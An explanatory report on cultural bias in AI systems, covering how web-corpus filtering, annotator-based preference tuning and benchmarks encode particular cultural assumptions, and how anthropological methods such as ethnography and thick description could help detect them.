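# Cultural bias in AI training data, objectives and interpretation, and how anthropological methods could detect it

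## What cultural bias and ethnography mean

Cultural bias in artificial intelligence is a systematic tilt towards one group's assumptions in a system that its makers or users present as general. It can occur in a chatbot that advises on manners, a program that draws weddings, or a test that ranks models by their "common sense". AI researchers mostly look for it with questionnaires and fixed tests. Anthropology, the comparative study of human societies, offers ethnography, the study of a group through long contact with its daily life (the word also covers the resulting written account). Anthropologists also tend to treat technology as something people make in particular circumstances. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, for example, describes algorithms as cultural artefacts shaped by human decisions.

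### From web text to a tested model

The language models behind chatbots go through broadly the same stages of training, and a question about manners can show what happens at each. Suppose a user asks whether to offer a second helping again after a guest has declined it. In much of the United States, a host accepts the refusal. In many Iranian homes, guests first refuse out of politeness, under a code of courtesy called taarof, and a host who doesn't offer again seems cold.

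The developer first gathers training data, the text, images and labels from which a model learns. A language model's training data is mostly text from the web. Much of that text is in English, and a good part of it comes from people whom psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), a label they coined because their own experiments over-represent the same people. The data therefore introduces an assumption about guests, because it will hold many pages in which a guest's "no, thank you" means no and far fewer in which it begins a negotiation.

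In pretraining, the next step, the developer's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. This penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average is the objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. Nothing in the formula concerns manners, but it weights every token equally, so a custom that fills more pages has more effect on the result. A large model may well learn both customs and keep them apart when the user mentions Tehran. The bias toward the more common custom shows when the user doesn't mention a place and the model falls back on a default.

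A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add preference tuning, which trains the model further towards answers that raters prefer or that fit written principles. In a common version, annotators (people who label data or compare model answers) pick the better of two answers. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score higher. If most of the annotators find "offer twice more" pushy, that advice gets a low score, and the chatbot learns to advise against it for the Iranian host too. Here the assumption enters through the objective, because the chatbot is trained towards what those annotators consider better.

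Testing a model involves interpretation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its makers supply a ground truth, the answers they treat as correct. When answers are paragraphs long, developers often use an automated grader, a second language model that scores the first. The grader or a human reader may mark down "offer twice more" as disregard for the guest's wishes.

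A cultural assumption can enter through the data, the objective or the interpretation, though these three overlap. An annotator's choice is data that also helps set the objective, and a developer can feed a grader's scores, which are interpretations, back into training.

### How the idea of culture changed

In this report, culture means the shared and disputed meanings, habits and norms by which a group of people interpret the world and act in it. Anthropologists took about a century to include dispute in their definition of culture.

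The usual starting point is Edward Burnett Tylor's 1871 definition of culture as "that complex whole which includes knowledge, beliefs, art, morals, law, custom" and whatever else people acquire as members of society (quoted in *The History of Anthropological Ideas*). *On the Edges of Anthropology* (Clifford, 2003) recalls that people were then thought to have more or less culture, and that English speakers could talk of "cultures" only towards the end of the century. Tylor and his British contemporaries worked in their studies from the reports of missionaries, traders and travellers. *Ethnography* (Howell, 2018) says they placed each society on an evolutionary ladder with their own at the top.

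Franz Boas, a German anthropologist who set up the anthropology department at Columbia University in 1899, rejected the ranking of cultures from primitive to civilized. He studied the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest for more than twenty years and taught his students to study each culture by its own beliefs and values, a position known as cultural relativism. Anthropologists now dispute its extreme form, which holds that nothing essentially human transcends culture. Howell argues that fieldwork refutes the idea of many separate humanities. Relativism has lasted better as a rule of procedure, which is to find out what an act means to the people involved before judging it, such as what a refusal means to a guest before judging the host.

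The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz wrote in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) that human beings live in "webs of significance" they have spun themselves, and that culture is those webs. He insisted that the webs are public. A person may know how to wink, but a wink works only because other people recognise the code. He saw the study of culture as a search for meaning, closer to literary criticism than to an experimental science looking for laws.

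Describing culture as a web can still imply that a whole people shares it, and the next generation of anthropologists criticized that idea. Keesing, in *Theories of Culture Revisited*, complained that colleagues talked as if "Balinese culture" could do or believe things, and as if everyone in Bali had shared one coherent, lasting outlook. Clifford and Marcus (1986), in *Writing Culture*, collected essays that treated culture as "seriously contested codes and representations". In his introduction, Clifford added that cultures "do not hold still for their portraits", so a writer who portrays one as fixed has simplified it and left people out.

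Lila Abu-Lughod, who did long fieldwork among the Awlad 'Ali Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert, went further. In a 1991 essay quoted in Sheedy (2023), *Lila Abu-Lughod*, she wrote that culture "is the essential tool for making other". She argued that anthropologists help maintain the difference between "us" and "them" by explaining it. In the essay's Spanish version, *Escribir contra la cultura*, she points out that Clifford and Marcus had themselves excluded feminists and "halfies", people whose national or cultural identity is mixed through migration, schooling abroad or parentage. Her own answer was to write about particular people. MERIP (1995), reviewing her book *Writing Women's Worlds*, describes how she followed a few women's connected lives instead of presenting a typical Bedouin culture.

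This criticism applies to AI. A developer who tries to make a model "respect Bedouin culture" has already decided that there is a single Bedouin culture, and probably also who speaks for it.

### A country, a language and a culture

AI researchers often sort cultures by country because the surveys they use are organized that way. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a recurring fault of cultural benchmarks.

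A story from Geertz's field journal shows why it is a fault. In 1968 an informant told him about events in the highlands of central Morocco in 1912, just after the French arrived. Berber raiders broke into the house of a Jewish trader named Cohen, killed two visitors and took his goods. A local trade pact let Cohen claim four or five times his loss. The French had outlawed such pacts, but a French captain told Cohen to go ahead at his own risk. Cohen and the sheikh who held the pact with him seized the flock of the raiders' tribe, and after long talks the tribe agreed to pay five hundred sheep. When Cohen drove them home, the French took him for a spy working with rebels, jailed him and kept the sheep.

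Geertz finds three frames of interpretation in the episode, Jewish, Berber and French. The same flock was lawful damages in one frame and evidence of treason in another. Neither country nor language separates the frames, since all three existed within one country and Cohen spoke fluent Berber. Geertz also quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a visitor may master a country's language and still not understand its people. Speakers of one language can also live in different societies. Punjabi speakers live on both sides of the border between India and Pakistan, under different states and with different majority religions. A model could therefore write flawless Punjabi without understanding the culture of either group.

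### What cultural bias is not

An AI system is culturally biased if it systematically favours the assumptions of a group that a critic can name, and if somebody presents the system as general. One odd answer therefore does not count, nor does a tutor for Iranian etiquette that always assumes taarof, since it is presented as specific to Iranian culture. Factual error, demographic discrimination and a legitimate choice of values are related to cultural bias but call for different remedies.

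If a chatbot dates the Sinhala and Tamil New Year to January, that is a factual error, which anyone can check in an almanac. Suppose instead that a user in Colombo asks for help with new year greetings, and the chatbot writes about 1 January without mentioning the April festival. Every sentence may be true, but the response rests on the assumption that "new year" means 1 January, and correcting facts would not fix that.

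Demographic discrimination means treating people worse because of their race, sex, religion or a similar trait. It often overlaps with cultural bias, but a check for discrimination can itself be culturally biased. Some researchers measure the diversity of AI-generated images with automatic classifiers of skin tone. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) object that not every society divides along skin tone. Which groups are minorities also varies by country. Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. An image generator could pass the skin-tone check even if it left Hindus out of every picture of Pakistani life.

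Cultural bias is hardest to distinguish from a deliberate choice of values. A developer may have its chatbot refuse, everywhere, to help arrange the marriage of a fifteen-year-old. Some users will call that Western. The developer can reply that it has published the rule, that its reason (harm to the child) does not depend on where she lives, and that people in the societies concerned disagree about the custom. The last point draws on Abu-Lughod, because it denies that "their culture" has a single view. The refusal looks like a choice of values that the developer can defend openly. It would look more like cultural bias if the same chatbot also assumed, unasked, that adult children should leave home and choose a spouse without their parents, and the developer called this common sense. Reasonable people will draw the line in different places, and calling something a cultural bias does not prove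 that the developer ought to remove it.

### Winks and twitches

To tell an assumption from a fact, an observer has to understand what an act means to the people involved. Geertz took his account of this from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described boys rapidly contracting their right eyelids in what a camera would record as the same movement each time. One boy has a twitch. Another is winking at a friend, which means he is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, without the rest of the company noticing. A third mocks the wink with an exaggerated one of his own, and might practise it first, alone at a mirror.

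Thin description records what happened, such as an eyelid closing. Thick description also explains what it meant to the people involved. In Ryle's fullest version of the example, a boy is rehearsing a parody of a friend's fake wink. Similarly, a transcript of the guest's "no, thank you" records the three words but not the code that determines whether they amount to a refusal or a courtesy. AI researchers have adopted this vocabulary. Qadri and colleagues argue for "thick evaluations" of generated images and note that the sociologist Alondra Nelson has called for "thick alignment" of AI systems with human values.

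### How ethnographers work

Fieldwork begins with getting access to the people being studied. Howell spent eighteen months with the Chewong, hunter-gatherers in the Malaysian rainforest, and writes that anthropologists are more often at the mercy of the people they study than in charge of them. The newcomer settles in, joins a household if one will accept her, and learns the language, since anthropologists try not to work through interpreters. Sometimes there is nowhere to settle among the people being studied. When Howell later studied international adoption in Norway, she interviewed social workers, politicians, parents and adoptees, and travelled to Ethiopia with couples who were collecting their children. Other anthropologists work in banks and large companies, or among scientists and engineers. Their studies of scientists and engineers are called laboratory studies.

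Ethnography's central technique is participant observation, taking part in a group's activities while recording them. It takes a long time partly because what people say they do often differs from what they do, and interviews capture only what they say. Ethnographers also interview people, formally and in passing, but they compare the answers with what they have observed. They write field notes because details fade within months, and they also remember observations they may never write down, which Oxford University Press' *Ethnography* calls headnotes.

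Ethnographers start interpreting long before they write up their findings. Geertz described his data as "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what they are up to. He heard Cohen's story, for example, from someone telling it fifty-six years later. The ethnographer guesses at a meaning, watches whether the next events fit, and keeps the better guesses.

Because ethnography depends so much on one researcher, anthropologists ask for reflexivity, the researcher's examination of how their own position shapes what they find. Howell had already adopted a daughter from Nepal when she began the Norwegian study, and she reports that this raised the question of how far to pry into other families' lives. Reflexivity makes a researcher's bias easier for readers to see but does not remove it. *Writing Culture* calls ethnographic truths "inherently partial". One example it gives is Richard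 Price's work with the Saramaka of Suriname, whose elders deliberately leave out most of what they know whenever they tell their history. Howell accepts that fieldwork is personal, but warns that anthropologists could end up "debating away" the method that gives them anything to say.

### What ethnography can and cannot establish

A good ethnography can establish that a meaning exists, how it works in a given setting and who disputes it. It can reveal categories that no outsider would have put in a questionnaire. It can also disprove a universal claim. For example, one well-documented community where the first refusal is a formality is enough to show that a refusal doesn't mean the same thing everywhere.

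Ethnography cannot measure how common something is, because the ethnographer knows only a few dozen or a few hundred people and did not choose them at random. Geertz rejected treating one small town as the nation in miniature: anthropologists "don't study villages", he wrote, "they study *in* villages". He also rejected the idea that distant societies serve as natural laboratories, because the researcher can vary nothing there and so cannot isolate a cause. The method does allow generalisation within a case, as a doctor does when reasoning from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis.

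There is also no agreed procedure for telling a good interpretation from a bad one. Geertz admitted that interpretive work tends to escape systematic assessment, which he thought unacceptable in a field that calls itself a science. He added that coherence does not prove an interpretation right, since nothing is as coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". This is a weakness when the reader is an engineer deciding whether to retrain a model, and it is one reason to keep thin description as well. Qadri and colleagues cite the anthropologist John Jackson, who values thin description as a "baseline empiricism" from which to start. An ethnographer who spends months at Iranian dinner tables may learn that the first refusal is a courtesy, but it takes a survey to find out how many households still observe it and a large batch of test questions to find out how often a chatbot misses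 it.

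## How web text and labels carry culture into a model

Developers usually start a text corpus from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. A raw snapshot is full of menus, computer code, pornography and privacy policies copied thousands of times, so developers filter it. For each filter, somebody has to choose a rule for what counts as English, as decent or as well written.

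### What the filters removed from C4

Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and trained the model T5 on it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus in stages to see what each stage kept. They began with 1.1 billion English-language pages. The cleaning rules dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. The language rule probably excluded bilingual writers most often, since a page that mixes English with Hindi or Spanish easily falls below 99%. About 395 million pages passed these rules, and a blocklist of "bad" words then reduced the total to 365 million.

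Just over half of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. India and Nigeria have some of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, but India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria only 0.03%. Server location is a rough guide to authorship, because a newspaper in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia, but rented servers are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

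The blocklist was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In C4, one listed word anywhere on a page removed the whole page. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Using a dialect detector, the researchers also found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The filter matches words regardless of who is speaking or what they mean, so a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without offence is filtered in the same way as abuse.

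These rates are approximate because they come from a detector trained on tweets and US census data. African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus. If the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in that dialect, restoring them all would raise its share to only about 0.11%, so the filter worsened a shortage that mostly existed already.

### Whose writing counts as good

OpenAI also filtered the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, for quality. It trained a classifier to tell trusted text (Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful for this because a ZIP code links each one to census data about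 the place its writers come from.

Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated places. Each effect was small, but together they add up. Doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by one percentage point, and so did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. By the study's coefficients, a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults nearby have degrees, would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. These factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style also affected scores. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points.

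The classifier favored text that resembled Wikipedia, news and published books, which was not always better writing. It gave reliable and unreliable news sites the same scores and rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues call the assumption behind such a choice of sources a language ideology, a usually unspoken belief about whose way of writing is correct. All the newspapers were American, so the evidence concerns class and region within one country. English from Lagos or Lahore might score higher or lower.

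Later developers used different filtering rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a language threshold of 0.65 and a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains. The developers of OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus, took their list of adult sites from a collection that schools use to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Blocking by site avoids excluding a medical page just because it contains a listed word. Using the schools' list also means that a standard meant for schoolchildren helps shape a corpus for general use.

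### ImageNet's categories of person

An assumption can enter an image dataset through its list of categories, before anyone labels a picture. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, made possible the 2012 advances in image recognition that set the direction of later AI research. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The "person" category had 2,833 subcategories (Schmer-Galunder, 2026, *Culture in the Code*).

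In a 2019 essay, *Excavating AI*, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described photographs in some of ImageNet's categories for people. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a young man drinking beer an "alcoholic". *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* traces the abusive and outdated terms to WordNet. A dictionary has good reason to list insults, since people use them, but using "failure" as a category for photographs implies that one can recognise a failure by looking. The picture of the young man supports the thin description that he is drinking beer, but not the moral judgement that the label adds.

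ImageNet's own team then audited its categories of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reports that twelve graduate students from one department, who came from four countries, reviewed 2,832 categories and marked 1,593 as unsafe. Those 1,593 held 600,040 images, about half of all the images of people. The team warned that "safe" meant only that a word was inoffensive, and that inferring the label from a photograph might still be impossible or unethical. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal of the unsafe categories but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper problems. The team's warning supports their doubt, because deleting offensive words does not end the practice of sorting strangers into kinds of person by their looks.

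### Current corpora and synthetic text

Outsiders cannot repeat these audits on today's leading models because the developers don't publish their training text. Researchers therefore study open substitutes or infer what the training text contains from the models' output. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) gave six models 304 questions about food, family and leisure, each with four valid answers from different places. After adjusting for how often each place appeared, British and American answers together made up about 35% of the models' choices, compared with 17% if choices had been spread evenly over the 12 places. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers made up 3% each. Telling the models where the user lived, and that the user wanted something locally appropriate, raised the share of matching answers to between 50% and 66%. This helped well-documented cultures more, so the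 gap between them and the others widened in all six models.

Arora and colleagues attribute the pattern to unbalanced training data but did not examine any. All six models also went through further training to follow instructions, and annotators' judgements at that stage could produce the same pattern.

Corpora now also contain text that other models wrote. Some machine-made text was already present in C4, whose largest single source was Google's patent site, which automatically translates foreign patents into English. Schmer-Galunder cites experiments in which researchers trained models on AI-generated data over several generations, and each generation lost more of the variety in the original data, an effect known as model collapse. She compares it to the German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees, and whose successors saw the forests sicken. If the comparison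 holds, uncommon customs would disappear first, because a model has the fewest examples of them to copy. This is plausible, but it remains an analogy until someone tracks particular customs through the generations. Developers who keep human text in the training data should lose less variety.

### The Cultural Bias Score

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, devised a way to measure a model's cultural bias directly. They collected 20,368 names, foods, drinks, places and similar items, each associated with either Arab or Western culture. They also took 628 sentences from Arabic Twitter posts and blanked out the item each one mentioned. In 250 of them, only an Arab item makes sense, as when a writer boasts of her Arab cooking and says that today she made ___. The other 378 contain no cultural cue.

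The Cultural Bias Score is the percentage of comparisons that the foreign item wins. For a sentence *t*, with *N* local items *a* and *M* foreign items *b*:

CBS(*t*) = 100 × (number of pairs in which P(*b* | *t*) > P(*a* | *t*)) / (*N* × *M*)

P(*a* | *t*) is the probability the model gives to item *a* as the missing word. With 50 Arab dishes and 50 Western ones, there are 2,500 pairs. If the Western dish is more probable in 1,000 of them, the score is 40. A score of 50 means no overall preference. In the sentence about Arab cooking, a good model should score close to 0.

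Naous and colleagues tested 16 models, and most averaged between 40 and 60 on the sentences with an Arab cue. They describe this as a preference for Western items, though a score near 50 suggests that the cue did not affect how the models ranked the items. Scores were about the same on sentences without a cue, which supports this reading. Models trained only on Arabic did little better than multilingual ones. Putting a few Arab examples in front of the sentence lowered the score for most models.

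The test treats "Arab" as one culture, so a model could score a perfect 0 even if it suggested Omani dishes to Moroccan users. Naous and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finer distinctions to later work.

### How word frequency can reverse the verdict

Some words are common in almost any sentence, and a raw comparison of probabilities rewards them for it. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to two words in a sentence with a local cue:

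| | Probability in the sentence | Probability overall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign word | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Local word | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 |

The raw score counts this pair in favour of the foreign word, which is twice as probable as the local one. A score normalised for frequency compares how much the cue raised each word's probability above its usual level. This counts the pair in favour of the local word, because the cue made it five times as likely as usual and the foreign word only twice as likely.

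*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this adjustment into the score. It ranks each word by log P(word | sentence) − α log P(word), where α sets how much of the word's ordinary frequency to subtract. Setting α = 0 gives the raw score, and α = 1 applies the full correction. In the example, the foreign word's lead is log 2 − α log 5, or about 0.69 − 1.61α, so it loses that lead once α passes 0.43. Lee and colleagues use α = 1 for all their tests, but for part of the training they use 0.3, at which the foreign word would still score higher. A researcher can therefore reverse the result for this pair by changing α, without changing the model.

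The raw score is the better measure of bias, because a user in Seoul gets whichever word is more probable, even if that word is common everywhere. An unbalanced corpus also distorts the overall frequency of words, so subtracting that frequency hides part of the problem. The normalised score measures whether the model responded to the cue. In the example it did, but the response was too small to outweigh the higher overall probability of the common word. This distinction is useful to engineers, because a model that doesn't respond to cues needs a different fix from one that responds but still gives common words a higher probability. Normalising also corrects most of the disadvantage of names that the software splits into many tokens, which get a low probability in any sentence. Researchers should ideally report both scores.

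### An attempted correction

Because Lee and colleagues normalise their figures, they cannot be compared with the earlier ones. They tested four openly available models in ten language settings, from Korean and Japanese to Urdu and Arabic. On sentences with a local cue, the models averaged 43. A model that responded well to cues would have scored near 0 once word frequency was accounted for, so the frequency of Western words cannot be the whole explanation.

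Standard methods of removing bias train a model to treat two groups alike in every context, so it would suggest espresso as readily as sikhye, a sweet Korean rice drink, to someone who asked for a Korean dessert drink. CoCoA instead trains the model on pairs of sentences. One sentence in a pair might ask for a Korean drink, and training raises sikhye's score above espresso's in that context. The other only mentions someone drinking alone at home, so training brings the two drinks' scores closer together. A further penalty keeps the scores in such neutral sentences close to the original model's.

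On sentences and words that the models had not seen in training, the average score fell from 43 to 24. In neutral sentences it was 50.2, almost exactly balanced. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, lost at most 0.38 percentage points on any of five general ability tests. Telling the same model in the prompt that it had a Korean or Arab background barely changed its score, from 36.4 to 36.2, whereas with CoCoA the score was 15.2. Google's Gemma improved less than Llama. Across five of the languages, its average fell from 45.3 to 31.7, while Llama's fell from 33.1 to 9.0.

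According to an appendix to the paper, however, training made Western words about a thousand times less probable on average in sentences with a cue, and local words only about a quarter more probable. Lee and colleagues reply that espresso is a wrong answer in those sentences, and that Western words became no less probable in neutral ones. This answers the worry that the model now avoids Western things in general. But the score only compares the two words in each pair, so it improves when espresso becomes less probable, even if sikhye becomes hardly more probable. Someone who asks the model for a Korean drink in an open conversation may get neither, and Lee and colleagues did not test open-ended writing.

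### Does unbalanced text cause the tilt?

Researchers can trace a model's outputs back to its training text only if the corpus is public. For *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, which meets this condition. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture was probably eating or wearing, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. For each item the model produced, they found the documents that mentioned it near the culture's name and were mainly about that culture, then calculated what share these were of all documents containing the item. If one culture's share was far higher than the others', they counted the item as memorised for that culture.

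The model had memorised more items for cultures that appear in more documents. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would be a perfect match. For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model had memorised no clothing items. It also used items from well-documented cultures in answers about others, such as when it put Korean neighbours in kimonos. But most answers were generic. Items the model offered for at least half the cultures, such as chicken or jeans, dominated 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers.

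These generic answers may be reasonable for clothing, though Li and colleagues consider them undesirable. A Japanese neighbour probably is wearing jeans, and a model that always answered "kimono" would be repeating a stereotype. The correlations support the claim that the amount of text about a culture affects what a model can produce about it, but they don't prove it, because nobody retrained the model on a different mixture of text. Similarly, Dodge and colleagues found that a model built on T5 linked "Jewish" with good qualities more often than "Arab", and that C4 also used more positive words around "Jewish", but they said they had not shown a causal link.

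In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out a name, dish or place from the same passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 96% of Western places but only 81% of Arab ones. In English, the gap almost vanished (99.9% and 98.6%). If the model simply lacked knowledge of Arab places, it should have struggled in English too.

Part of the trouble is that many Arab places and dishes have names that are also ordinary Arabic words. Makloube, a rice dish, also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" in Arabic letters can only mean lasagna. Farsi and Urdu use the Arabic script too, which adds false matches. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Farsi word for "weight". Models were most accurate on items that appeared between about a thousand and a hundred thousand times in a large web corpus, and less accurate on those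 that appeared more than a million times, many of which were everyday words. Tokenisation makes this worse. Software that builds its vocabulary by frequency gives a common word a single token, so the model starts with the same input for the dish and the adjective. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worst on such words.

Adding more Arabic text does not by itself remove the Western bias. It helps with rare items, which models also handled badly, but for common ones it may only add more sentences in which makloube means "flipped" rather than the dish. The effect also depends on what the text is about. Naous and colleagues trained the same simple word-counting model on six Arabic corpora and compared how strongly each version leaned Western. Wikipedia, which developers often treat as their best source, produced the most Western-leaning model because many of its Arabic articles are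 about Western subjects. International news came next, followed by general web pages, some of which may be machine translations from English. Local newspapers and Twitter posts produced the least Western-leaning models. The corpora also differed in size, and a word counter is far simpler than a modern chatbot, but of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how a change in the text affects the model.

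## How preference tuning turns one group's judgement into a target

Pretraining gives a model the habits of its corpus, and preference tuning then moves it towards what particular people approve of. OpenAI established the usual procedure with InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers word by word. This step, supervised fine-tuning, has the same objective as pretraining but uses a small, chosen set of texts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which guided the rest of the tuning.

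The contractors preferred the answers of a small tuned model to those of an untuned GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### A score fitted to comparisons

The reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

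P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

The prediction depends only on the gap *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B). A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of annotators will choose A. Training lowers the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser), the same kind of penalty as in pretraining.

In the example of the guest who declines a second helping, answer A is to accept the refusal, answer B is to offer twice more, and 70 of 100 annotators choose A. With a gap of 0 between the answers' scores, the average penalty is 0.69. With a gap of 3, the model predicts A 95% of the time, and the 30 choices of B raise the average penalty to 0.95. The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the predicted share matches the actual one, at *d* = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The minority preference is still represented at this stage, because a reward model with that gap predicts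 that 30% of people prefer B.

### How a minority of 30% can shrink to 1.4%

The loss comes in the next step, when the developer trains the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a chatbot trained on its score without restraint drifts into answers that score well and read badly. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers this gives

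odds of A after tuning = starting odds of A × exp(*d*/β)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β = 1, the odds become 7 to 3, and the chatbot gives A 70% of the time, matching the share of annotators who preferred it. Lowering β to 0.2 raises these odds to the fifth power, (7/3)⁵ or about 69 to 1. The chatbot then gives A 98.6% of the time and B, which 30% of the annotators preferred, only 1.4% of the time. The annotators didn't choose this result, and the engineer probably set β for other reasons.

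| Share of A before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 99.8% |

The match at β = 1 also depends on the model starting out evenly split between the two answers. If the corpus has already taught it to give A nine times in ten, tuning on a 70–30 split makes the imbalance worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace the distortion to the penalty that β weights, which carries the starting model's bias into the tuned one even if the reward model is perfect. They call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%.

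The calculation assumes that only two answers exist, that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that one reward serves everybody, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so 98.6% shows the direction of the pressure but does not predict what any given chatbot will do. If the 30 annotators had got a sum wrong, a developer would want training to remove their answer, but the formula does not distinguish an error from a different custom.

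Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the optimum reproduces the reward model's proportions. On two small models, this cut the distance from those proportions by 29% and 41%. In the dinner guest example, though, the chatbot would give answer B to three in ten hosts at random, including some in Ohio, and would still tell seven in ten hosts in Tehran that no means no.

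### Who compares, and on whose instructions

The figure of 70 out of 100 depends on who the hundred are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), on an earlier OpenAI project, reports that the 21 annotators who answered a voluntary survey had varied backgrounds but were "more likely to be White and American". For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited contractors through Upwork and ScaleAI. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), they received detailed instructions on judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and a shared chat room for questions. OpenAI also screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes. This screening keeps out careless workers, but it can also exclude someone who reads the question carefully and disagrees, for instance because she grew up with taarof.

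Hiring annotators more widely may therefore change less than one would expect, because they still have to use the categories in the firm's instructions. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that most annotation workers live in poorer countries, while the firms that write the instructions are mostly in WEIRD ones. A worker in Nairobi may have to sort faces by the race and gender categories of an American census form, and she seldom has a way to object that the categories make no sense to her. Smart and colleagues compare annotation with laboratory psychology, where researchers long assumed that any undergraduate could represent humanity. Annotation firms make a similar assumption when they treat workers as interchangeable and take the agreement of as few as three as the correct label.

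They also raise the possibility of an "inverse WEIRD" effect, in which people outside WEIRD societies label material from those societies and misunderstand it. For example, annotators may mark a reclaimed slur as abuse. In an experiment they cite, annotators' bias against Black American English disappeared once the annotators were told a text resembled that dialect. The information may have corrected their reading, or they may just have wanted to avoid looking racist.

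*Discipline and Label* bases its argument on other people's studies and contains no new data. It also describes two influences on labels, the instructions and the workers' own backgrounds, and the more one determines the labels, the less the other can. Presumably both matter, but measuring how much would require giving the same items to several groups of annotators under several sets of instructions.

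### What changes when other people do the choosing

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, did vary the people who rated the answers. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models about subjects the participants chose, including controversial ones. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers did not tell participants what makes an answer good.

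The ranking of models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who asks one group to pick a model and gives that model to everyone. When only men chose, other participants tended to get a model they liked less. When 100 white Americans chose, the US sample as a whole did slightly better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants did worse, which an average would have hidden. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three random rivals.

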